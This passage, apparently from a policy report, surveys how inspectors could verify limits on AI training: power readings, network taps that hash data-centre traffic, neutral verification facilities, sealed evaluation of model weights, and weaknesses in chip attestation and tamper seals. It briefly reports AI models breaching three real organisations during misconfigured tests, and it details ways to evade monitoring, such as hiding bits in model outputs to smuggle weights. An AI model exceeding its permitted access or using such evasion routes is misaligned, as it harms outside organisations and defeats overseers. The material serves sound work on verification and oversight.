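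The high pay of AI experts is a more practical reason to send out fewer inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could hire only a few such engineers would not want them to spend their time travelling. But someone would still have to interpret the remote readings, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Electricity grid data might show that a data centre was busy, but not which of the two it was training.

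Power meters inside the data centre would give finer readings, but these are still hard to convert into a count of operations. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's useful work can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job and how well the engineers have programmed it. They suggest that inspectors should assume, when accounting for compute, that the declared jobs ran efficiently.

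At half their full speed, the example developer's 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would be only about 8 per cent of that, so inspectors whose estimates were out by 10 per cent could miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### How a network tap would work

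Network taps could provide much more specific evidence, because they capture what the chips receive and send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would process all the data entering and leaving a data centre (its input and output, or I/O). The device is meant to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

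1. **Cleaning the traffic.** Networks carry data in small packets. The device overwrites parts of each packet in which a developer could hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. Some of the replacement values have to be random. The developer and the inspector each contribute to these, so neither can choose the result.
2. **Hashing.** A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector, through an optical fibre.
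3. **Splitting the signal.** A passive splitter on that fibre divides the light and gives the developer a copy of whatever the inspector receives. The developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.
4. **Storage.** Both parties keep the hashes and record when they arrived. The developer also keeps the original data.
5. **Random challenge.** At any later time, the inspector can choose some of the hashes at random. The developer must then supply the matching data to a secure facility, which does not show them to the inspector.
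6. **Checking.** Computers at the facility hash the data again to see whether they match. They also rerun the work to see whether the declared model would have produced those outputs from those inputs.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. One user receives an answer of 120 tokens, and the next receives an answer of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If an inspector challenges that hash, the developer has to produce both users' questions and enough of the answers to recreate the 150 packets exactly.

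The sampling formula for missing chips applies here too. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Storing the data looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and assume a wasteful format that uses 200 bytes per token. To keep a year's records, the developer would need about 1,260 petabytes of storage. The hard drives would cost around €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with that many chips.

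The developer also needs to know that the hashes will not reveal its users' conversations. An inspector cannot reverse a hash but can hash likely messages and look for a match. If each hash covered only one token, a table of about 200,000 entries could be enough to recover every word. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore hash longer passages, which makes the number of possible messages too large to search.

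Cankaya, the scheme's lead author, has since made it part of a larger design in a draft paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. In that design, a developer who cannot produce data that match a challenged hash fails the check outright. If the data match but rerunning the work gives a different output, the parties investigate, because the developer may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them, because a developer could otherwise blame every mismatch on a technical fault. The draft does not specify that procedure.

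### What nobody has demonstrated

Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that the parts are well established. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of network taps to record trading, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second. The designers of that equipment assumed that one party could trust it, but here two rivals must be able to check the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Specialists would then need to test it by attacking it.

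Hidden messages in the answers of AI models are a more serious difficulty. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic can change which word a model outputs, so a checker who reruns the work has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every output. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent systems that achieve it under fixed conditions. For now, though, they consider these hidden messages by far the largest remaining leak.

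A tap at the edge of the data centre also cannot detect work whose results stay inside. The example developer could complete its run of 10²⁵ operations without sending the weights anywhere, so an inspector would have no false record of outgoing data to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to check at random that the declared work was genuine. If the checks show that it was, and it would have kept the chips fully busy, the developer had no capacity left for a hidden run. This argument is much weaker if the developer claims that the data centre was half idle. Some secret work might also have a very short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that no tap could stop every such message.

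### Where to put the taps

Inspectors could see more of the work by placing taps further inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues compare taps on individual chips with taps between servers or larger groups of machines. The table also includes the boundary tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose.

| Position | Amount of data | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a chip and its memory or neighbouring chips | Terabytes a second at each tap | Most of what the chip exchanges while it works | Manufacturers would have to modify or replace advanced, often proprietary parts |
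| Between servers or racks | Around 100 gigabytes a second at each tap | Data that groups of chips exchange, including during training | Less detail, and still too much data to store in full |
| At the edge of the data centre | About 40 gigabytes a second for all the answers from 100,000 chips | Questions, answers and files that enter or leave | Cannot directly show work that stays inside |

The boundary is attractive because little data crosses it. Four 100-gigabit cables could in principle carry all the answers from 100,000 chips, although Cankaya does not yet know how much other traffic a real data centre sends. By contrast, a single tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

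Inspectors would then have to show from the captured data that the machines ran the declared program and nothing else, a problem that Baker and colleagues call unsolved. They might predict the traffic the program should produce, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Neither method would work if the chips encrypted their messages and the developer kept the keys.

To monitor chips that serve users, Cankaya would put taps around groups of a few hundred, so that the heaviest traffic stays within each group. Training is harder to monitor because many more chips exchange data. Inspectors would need either one boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on its internal networks, where it is still unclear whether passive splitters will work at the required speeds. A limit on training runs, like the one in the example, therefore depends more heavily on the taps that are hardest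 to build.

Cankaya suggests supplementing the taps with memory challenges, in which a device requests a randomly chosen piece of the data a machine should be holding and times the reply. Reading a machine's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. If inspectors first filled the whole memory with random data, correct and prompt replies would show that no room remained for a hidden model. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's in this way.

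### The equipment is still in the developer's building

The main objection to remote measurement is that the developer controls the place where the readings are taken. If the developer interfered with a sensor or sent some data around a tap, inspectors elsewhere might receive a consistent record of only part of the work. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design fails unless all communication passes through their device. They leave guarding the building to others, and mention radio signals and power lines as examples of routes a tap would not cover.

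Grid data and satellite images largely avoid the objection because they come from outside the building. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty forbid countries from obstructing this kind of monitoring, as some bilateral arms treaties did. But these sources are far too coarse to show which model a developer has trained.

When readings are taken inside a developer's facility, inspectors can install the equipment themselves and return to check it. In Cankaya's design, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables to the taps, and anyone who entered and touched a device. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and seals. A simple splitter is made of fused glass fibres and has no electronics, so either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on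 the simplest possible designs and publish them. The developer would then scan the devices for hidden spying functions, and the inspector would open a random sample to look for tampering.

A developer could not simply switch off a tap either, because the inspector would notice the hashes had stopped. It would have to make the tap produce false hashes and later supply data that matched them and passed the check.

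This seems a good answer to the objection, but it gives up some of the advantages of remote measurement. Cankaya treats physical security as a precondition, so the inspected country would still have to accept foreign equipment in its data centres and let people in to examine it. Inspectors would benefit mainly from examining fewer and simpler things than the AI chips themselves, and from never needing to read the developer's data.

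The reply does not apply to the kind of remote access OpenMined describes, because the developer owns the server and the auditor has installed nothing that could confirm which model is running. Remote attestation might confirm this if the chip's key stayed secret. For the taps, Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices will give full assurance against a highly capable government in the near future, if ever, and would therefore keep the equipment under watch for as long as it is in use.

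## The case for moving chips, models or records to another site

Equipment is easier to keep under constant watch in a building that the developer does not control, so several proposals move the evidence off the developer's site. A developer could send a sample of its chips to a neutral laboratory, send training records to a jointly guarded data centre that repeats part of the work, or send a model's weights to an outside evaluator or a government facility.

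Both sides could prefer sending items to another site over an on-site visit. The developer keeps inspectors out of buildings where they might see other projects, and Shavit expects this to appeal most to developers that worry about security. The inspectors can use heavy laboratory equipment and computers they have checked, without relying on the developer's staff and network. But they can examine only what arrives, so the inspection's value depends heavily on how the parties choose what to send.

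### Sending sampled chips to a neutral site

A visit costs less when several of the sampled chips are in the same data centre. If the chips are sent to another site instead, the check would go roughly as follows.

1. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a directory of the chips each developer owns.
2. The developer's staff pull out the server that holds each chip and remove its storage drives, which may contain models or customers' data.
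3. The server travels to the neutral site under a tamper-evident seal.
4. The inspectors compare the serial number with the one they asked for.
5. They read the hashes of model weights that the firmware logged, and compare them with the developer's training records.
6. They examine the chip for signs that somebody has interfered with the logging.

Removing the drives does not necessarily remove the evidence. In Shavit's design, the full copy of the weights goes into storage that the developer controls, but the firmware keeps a much smaller hash of them in on-chip memory that only it can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the inspectors trust, and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. Some AI chips may lack the security hardware for this. Their owners might have to attach them permanently to an ordinary processor that has it, and the two would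 have to travel together.

The lost work seems modest. By the earlier sampling formula, the developer with 100,000 chips would send about 63 a month. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, so if all 63 came from different servers, about 500 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the stock, would be out of use at a time, even if each trip took a whole month.

A harder problem is that the inspectors could alter the chips before the developer gets them back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check one another's compliance, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that if either side tests a device alone in a closed laboratory, the other may suspect sabotage. Taking turns does not generally help, because whoever has the device last could change it. They propose a "hardware verification facility", where engineers from both sides examine the device together. A neutral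 inspection site would probably have to work the same way, so the inspectors would give up some of the freedom they gained by leaving the developer's building.

### The gap between selection and handover

Inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip. Shavit would start it at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with the fine circuitry that efficient AI training requires. They send the silicon to other companies for cutting and packaging, and if any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The chain would end with the final owner, who would be named in the directory and have to report any resale or damage. The chip may then spend years in the owner's data centre, and the directory would not show what anyone had done to it there.

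The risk of tampering is greatest just after the inspectors announce which chips they have chosen. In the earlier example, a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations, spread over a month, used about 3,800 chips. A sample of 63 would contain on average two or three that held evidence of the run. Once the developer knew which chips were in the sample, it would need to doctor only those two or three, instead of the thousands it would have had to doctor beforehand to feel safe. Random selection therefore protects the inspectors only if the developer cannot tamper with the chosen chips before handing them over.

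Shavit considers the possibility that a developer could run its chips on old firmware that keeps no logs, then install the approved version shortly before an inspection. He suggests requiring each chip to attest remotely, well in advance, that it already has the new firmware. Sending hashes to the inspectors' server as the chip makes them would also help, because the developer could not delete them after learning which chips the inspectors wanted. Both precautions rely on the chip's key staying secret.

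The parties could also shorten the gap before the chip is sealed. An inspector could watch staff take the server out of the rack and apply the seal on the spot, or a trusted camera could record the removal. Either would weaken the developer's main reason for preferring transfer, which is to keep outsiders away from its machines. Without a witness, the seal protects the chip only during the journey, not in the hours or days before it.

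A developer might also claim that a selected chip has failed, which would be plausible because AI chips often fail. Shavit suggests an investigation if one owner loses many chips or destroys them beyond recognition. That threshold seems too high for chips that inspectors have already selected, since two or three reported failures could remove all the evidence in the sample. A stricter agreement could require the developer to deliver the broken chip or fail the check.

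### A data centre that both sides can check

Training records are easier to move than chips, but they may be the most valuable secrets a developer has. Shavit proposes that the two sides check them on a small "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. As with the network taps, the developer first hands over only hashes. It later brings the records chosen by the inspectors to the cluster, where they are checked against those hashes.

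The cluster then repeats a short stretch of training, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and checks whether the result is close to the weights a chip logged. The cluster can be small because it repeats only short stretches, whereas rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original training. It reports only "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. The inspectors can also run agreed programs on the records, for example to test the finished model or to find out whether the training data included code for cyberattacks.

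Harack and colleagues expand this idea into a "neutral mutually verified data centre". The parties to an agreement would build it together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with any of them. A third state or an international institution would control it, and nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent.

Each side would check the building and its contents for itself. Inspectors would be on site often at first, to confirm that the construction follows the plans and that the machines and cables match an agreed list. They would return when equipment needed replacing, when one side raised a suspicion, and at random. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors would monitor for anyone touching the machines, without recording what the chips were computing.

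The two sides would also read each other's code before it ran, and use remote attestation to confirm that the machines were running that code. They would have to hide some of it, such as the developer's algorithms or the inspectors' test questions. A developer would then want proof that a hidden test did not also copy its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest running further tests on the hidden parts, but they think a general solution still needs research.

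Ideally, only the results would leave the building, and the facility would then delete the developer's data. This becomes harder if the result of an automated check is ambiguous and a person has to look at the data, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. Harack and colleagues suggest that these assessors send out only a yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from far outside. Afterwards, the parties might bar them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which would be unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei offer a milder precedent, since they already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled premises.

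Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately. They estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates cover the whole scheme, including equipment in the developers' own data centres. But Harack and colleagues also write that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build the neutral facility, so the estimates are best read as what might happen if no serious obstacle appears.

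Security is the main obstacle, because the building would hold secrets that several governments badly want. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues that Harack and colleagues cite, found that few if any institutions could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable attackers. Cutting the building off from all networks would help, but it would also stop sensor readings from leaving, and it is unclear how each side would then keep watch from home. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that rivals can jointly secure among the things that still need to be built.

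The chips inside are also hard to check, because nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it needs no processor that both sides trust. The facility that later receives the data can't avoid it, because it needs AI chips to rerun the developer's models. Shavit thinks a separate cluster for each type of chip may be useful to avoid compatibility problems, but this would give the parties more hardware to check. Even with computers they had chosen and guarded, the inspectors would still depend on the manufacturer.

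The developer would also have running costs. It has to keep its training records until the inspectors have finished with them, and each saved copy of a large model may take up terabytes. Shavit expects the cost of checking to grow in proportion to the computing a developer does. He thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

### Sending the model to an evaluator

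Evaluators need to run a model to find out what it can do. A copy of the weights gives them the white-box access described earlier and lets them keep their test questions private. It is also the riskiest thing for a developer to hand over, because a thief can copy weights without leaving the gap in the inventory that a missing chip would. Shavit notes that the copies can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware.

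Developers are therefore reluctant to share weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators receive weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted weights of a leading model simply to keep test questions secret.

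Trask and colleagues tried a compromise, placing both the model and the evaluator's questions in a trusted execution environment on a rented cloud machine. The party that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power over it. Both sides must approve all code before it runs. Either side can hide part of its own code, but the software then restricts that part to a list of basic operations that cannot send data out. The evaluator receives summary scores, and the parties then dismantle the environment.

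In the trial, evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, with private safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and five rows of test data. The new trial is an advance because both sides risked exposing material they wanted to keep private.

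It is weaker evidence of how the scheme would work between hostile parties. The scheme should be secure unless the cloud company and the chipmaker collude, but here Google was both the cloud company and the developer, and half of the paper's authors work there. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the chipmakers not to help Google, and on the chip to withstand tampering by its owner. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the protection on this generation of chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. That is probably acceptable between cooperating organisations, but rival governments would want the machine in a building they both guarded.

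The trial also needed only one H100, while the largest models need many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes sealed computing as better suited to small checks on a single chip until it works reliably across a whole cluster. Nvidia has advertised that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, can do this with little loss of speed.

A government could instead test models in a secure facility of its own. This may suit a regulator and the companies it oversees. Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator could let industry and civil society groups verify the facility, to show that it was not taking private data. A foreign developer would have more to fear, because the host controls who and what can reach the site and could seize it. Harack and colleagues think that even in a neutral country, each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy every memory device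 in the building without the other's permission.

Whoever receives a model must also contain it. Many AI systems use the internet and other outside tools, so a realistic test may have to provide them. Harack and colleagues warn that a model with such tools could move data in or out of the facility, and that this may create problems no verification scheme can resolve. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Each additional site that receives a model needs its own correctly configured test environment. An evaluator could cut the site off from all networks, but could not then observe how the model behaves with live tools.

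### What each side gives up

Several designs try to keep confidential data inside a monitored facility. They differ in how much the developer must give up and what the inspectors must accept without verifying.

| Arrangement | What goes in and comes out | What the developer gives up | What the inspectors give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trusted cluster (Shavit) | Selected training records go in; "passed" or "failed" comes out | Must keep full records and let parts of them leave its buildings | Cannot read the records themselves |
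| Neutral data centre for checks (Harack and colleagues) | Records, weights and private tests go in; agreed results come out | Sole control of its secrets during the check | Must let the developer review their code and share control of the building |
| Sealed cloud machine (Trask and colleagues) | Weights and test questions go in; summary scores come out | Must run its model with test code it may see only in part | Cannot see the weights, and must trust the chipmaker and cloud company not to collude |
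| Neutral data centre for training as well (Harack and colleagues) | Development and checks both take place on site | Physical control of its chips, which it could lose if the agreement collapsed | Must help to guard a much larger site |

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to give inspectors more leverage. Before a newly trained model left the developer's data centre, hardware there would encrypt it with two keys, one from each side. The developer could not use the model until the inspectors had finished their checks and released their key. Because the developer would have spent a great deal on the model, it would have a strong reason to resolve any discrepancy quickly. But the inspectors could also delay a rival's product without good reason, and a developer would probably resist that more strongly than a visit.

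Military users might refuse to leave anything at a known site. For them, Harack and colleagues suggest a small data centre inside a shipping container, though they call the idea highly speculative. Both sides would inspect the container at a joint facility, and the owner would then take it to a secret location, where sensors would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. The sensor readings might give away the location, and the owner might have to bring the whole container back to replace a broken chip.

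In most of these arrangements the developer still supplies the item, and inspectors at the facility cannot tell whether it is representative. Random selection solves this problem for chips, provided the inventory is complete. For records, inspectors need hashes that chips or network taps produced at the developer's site during the work. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides will inspect and continuously monitor the hardware in the developer's data centre as well as in the neutral one. A developer that chose transfer to keep inspectors out would succeed only under a fairly weak agreement.

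Moving the training itself to a neutral data centre would avoid much of this difficulty. Inspectors could check the work on machines next to the ones that did it, and the records would never have to leave the site. A government that left the agreement might lose the chips it had placed there, so being willing to place them would be some evidence of good faith. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move their computing gradually and in step, so that neither took the whole risk first. A government with a forbidden project would presumably keep the chips for it at home, and inspectors would still have to search for those.

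## Can inspectors detect altered chips and broken seals?

Inspectors need to know whether the developer has altered the chips they examine. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's remote attestation and the mechanism that restricts it to approved firmware. He thinks inspectors may still be able to detect the tampering afterwards, because most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if it came in tamper-evident packaging. His sampling calculation depends on inspectors being able to detect such tampering.

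Later research suggests that attestation is easier to defeat than Shavit implied. There is much less evidence that inspectors would notice tampering, and most of it concerns circuit boards or individual chips rather than complete AI servers.

### How attestation fails

An AI server contains ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and attestation can involve both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on servers with Intel processors and Nvidia chips. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. The AI chip produces its own report. A remote checker verifies the two together, and the AI chip releases the session keys only if the whole chain is valid.

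In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the processor's part of this arrangement. It requires physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using off-the-shelf parts that cost under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

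Inspectors would depend on a processor's attestation, which is a signed statement that work is running in a sealed environment. That guarantee failed, because anyone who holds the signing key can sign the statement when it is false. Nvidia's attestation relies on the processor's, so the researchers could also show that AI work might run without any of the promised protection.

Two similar attacks had cost even less. SecurityWeek reported that BadRAM broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, and that the later Battering RAM broke both Intel's and AMD's with a $50 device. Battering RAM works only against an older type of server memory, while Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of Intel server processors as affected. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protections, cites the papers on Battering RAM and TEE.fail as published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security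 and Privacy, a leading academic conference.

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for these attacks, because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. SecurityWeek's article includes no response from Nvidia.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notice explains that these security features aim to protect customers even if an attacker controls all of a server's software. The makers exclude attackers with physical access, which is defensible for cloud computing, but a developer under inspection also controls the building. Researchers who build on these features tend to make the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using attestation to prove properties of large generative models, but it assumes that the hardware of Nvidia's H100 is trustworthy and leaves out both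 physical attacks and swapped AI chips.

The TEE.fail attack took keys from processors, whereas the activity log in Shavit's design would depend on the AI chip's own security, so the attack does not show that anyone can falsify the log. In an H100, that security rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. But Shavit's fallback of permanently pairing some AI chips with an ordinary processor would have the same weakness that TEE.fail exploited. The lack of a published break in the AI chip's own keys is also not very reassuring, because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

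Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about such features in general. One security expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they could get. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Security can improve when a company works at it. For example, bypassing the startup protection on an up-to-date iPhone is much harder than it was a decade ago. But makers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

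### Whether tampering can be done at scale

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a developer might tamper successfully with one chip but find it impractical to do so with thousands. It sorts potential cheats by their resources, and predicts that commercial firms will attack mainly through software and that well-funded groups outside government will attempt some physical attacks. Governments can open chips and edit their circuits in specialised laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would probably be too expensive even for them.

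The argument is convincing for laboratory work on silicon but less so for equipment that costs under $1,000. The forbidden run in the earlier example used about 3,800 chips, or 475 servers with eight chips each. Separate equipment for every server would cost less than $475,000, a small fraction of the price of the chips, so a company could afford the attack. The need for staff to tamper with hundreds of machines and keep quiet about it is probably a greater deterrent than the cost, although a government can demand secrecy more easily than a company can.

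### What an examination could reveal

Shavit's argument about damage applies best to a finished chip that somebody has opened. It applies less well to TEE.fail, because the researchers worked on the server's memory and didn't need to damage the AI chip. That work may well leave marks, but inspectors would have to examine the whole server and know that its parts were the original ones.

A change made at the factory leaves no damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the more serious threat from a government, because one backdoor in the design could affect an entire production run.

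Examiners have several ways to look for alterations, and each compares the device with some expectation of what it should be.

| Method | What examiners compare | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | The device and a trusted copy, or "golden sample" | Any difference they can see or measure | Somebody has to supply a sound copy |
| Imaging | Photographs or X-rays and the expected design | Added, missing or replaced parts | Expensive, slow for large numbers, and incomplete |
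| Electrical measurement | The device's electrical behaviour and the expected behaviour | Changes to a circuit board or its parts | Can miss small changes inside a chip |
| Physical fingerprint | A response that depends on chance variations in manufacture, and the factory's record of it | A substituted chip | Needs more research on security and practicality |
| Destructive examination | Microscope images of each layer and the claimed layout | Changes to the circuits themselves | Destroys the chip |

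Comparing a chip with a golden sample helps inspectors detect whether the developer altered it after delivery. But if the chipmaker put the same backdoor in every copy, the sample would contain it too and the comparison would show no difference. Physical fingerprints can confirm that a chip is the one that left the factory, but not that the factory made it honestly or that nobody has attached anything to it since.

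*Parasitic Circus* (2024) aims to detect tampering with circuit boards without a golden sample, a board known to be sound. It measures the impedance of the network that delivers power around the board, meaning how strongly the network opposes alternating current at different frequencies. An added part or a changed connection alters the measurements. Examiners would normally compare them with those from a golden sample, but *Parasitic Circus* offers evidence that a computer simulation could replace it if examiners know roughly how the components behave electrically. *PDNPulse* (2022) also uses the power network to detect altered boards.

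This could suit inspectors who have no board they trust, although they would still need an accurate design to simulate. A measurement also reflects the board's state only at the time of the examination, so it might reveal a device that is still attached but show little about one that was removed earlier.

Electrical measurement is less promising for small changes inside a chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that measuring the signals a chip gives off typically reveals an added circuit only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the original design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so by that rule the smallest detectable addition would contain between 8 million and 80 million transistors.

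A useful backdoor could be much smaller than the detection limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed security block that uses about 40,000 transistors to check a cryptographic licence. A hidden circuit of that size would be at least 200 times too small to detect. The limit dates from 2015, and examiners who measured only one region of the chip might detect smaller circuits, but the gap is large.

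Chips can also test themselves, which would be far cheaper than sending them to a laboratory, but the 2015 paper explains why inspectors should not rely on these self-tests. A self-test condenses its results into a short signature, and an attacker can design a change to the chip that leaves the signature unchanged. A dishonest manufacturer could also alter circuits added to detect tampering.

### Taking chips apart

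Destructive examination gives the most direct view of a chip's circuits. Examiners polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. According to Baker and colleagues, chip companies already use such methods to investigate failures and support intellectual-property lawsuits. Inspectors would then have to show that the images match the layout the designer disclosed, and that this layout carries out the claimed design with nothing added. They would also need to check the design itself for backdoors. Baker and colleagues say that how to compare a scanned chip with its design still needs research.

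A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so examining it layer by layer could be slow. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of the same chip, stripping each to a different layer, and scanning them all at once. This should work for a backdoor that the factory put in every copy. It would be much less useful if a developer had altered chips individually, because the copy stripped to a given layer might not have been altered there.

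The number of chips that inspectors would have to destroy seems manageable. If the developer had altered all 3,800 chips in its forbidden run, inspectors who took apart about 60 chips chosen at random from the 100,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 each, those 60 would cost $1.8 million. But if examiners recognised only half of the altered chips they looked at, they would need to take apart about 120 for the same chance of finding one.

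False alarms matter as much as missed tampering. If an examination wrongly flagged 1% of sound chips, the roughly 760 inspections a year in Shavit's programme would produce seven or eight false suspicions of a single honest developer, and each might start a dispute. Inspectors would need to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of any method they used. No study appears to report either rate for current AI servers.

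### Seals and enclosures

A seal would let inspectors check for one sign of entry instead of examining every part. It also addresses attacks like TEE.fail, which don't alter the AI chip but require someone to open the server. Inspectors could fit enclosures to existing machines. This matters because many chips already sold lack the security features that Shavit's system needs and, as he notes, may be impossible to upgrade.

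Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident server enclosures, ideally also hard to break into, with routine inspection of a random sample. They say suitable enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured. Some researchers would also have an enclosure erase the chip's secret keys, or permanently disable the chip, when it senses an intrusion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the designers of one such system think high physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise. Developers would also worry that a faulty sensor could destroy a working chip.

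The survey nevertheless argues that hardware does not need to be tamper-proof. For companies and other non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For governments, an attack only has to leave evidence that someone can find later. This standard seems right, but it depends on inspectors recognising a seal that someone has opened and carefully repaired, or replaced with a copy. A seal therefore needs a feature that is hard to reproduce, and inspectors need a reliable record of that feature from the day they fitted the seal.

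Nuclear inspectors' experience with seals is only partly reassuring, because few serious attempts at cheating are known. Seals also work better on containers that stay shut than on computers that need repairs. A developer with 100,000 chips would have about 12,500 servers. If each had to be opened for repair once every two years, staff would break about 17 seals a day. An inspector or a trusted camera would have to watch each repair, because a fake repair would otherwise be an obvious way to hide tampering.

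### Equipment that both sides can trust

Both sides also need to check the inspectors' own devices. A developer has to know that a sensor or camera in its data centre does not steal secrets or sabotage the machines, and the inspectors have to know that the developer has not altered it. Arms-control specialists call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. The two checks tend to conflict because each side wants time alone with the device but doesn't want the other to have it.

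Duplicates can ease the conflict. The inspectors might bring ten identical sensors, and the developer would choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the inspectors had bugged one sensor, it would have a one in ten chance of being installed. If they had bugged several, the developer would be certain to take at least one of them apart. The odds are the same as in Aumann and Lindell's protocol with ten copies of a computation. Inspectors could later remove and dismantle a random sample of installed sensors to guard against tampering by the developer.

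Choosing devices at random helps only if taking one apart would reveal the alteration, which is another reason to keep designs simple. Baker and colleagues would also let the developer oversee manufacture and physically limit what a device can transmit. In many cases they would disconnect it from the internet, so that it could not send secrets to the inspectors or receive an order to disrupt many machines at once. The inspectors could buy components from suppliers they trust.

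These precautions are harder to apply to the powerful chips that would analyse the readings or rerun parts of the developer's work. Baker and colleagues use the term "mutually secured chips" for chips that both sides trust for this purpose. At the developer's site, both sides would have to vet them much as they vet sensors, but scanning a whole AI chip and obtaining its full design would be much harder.

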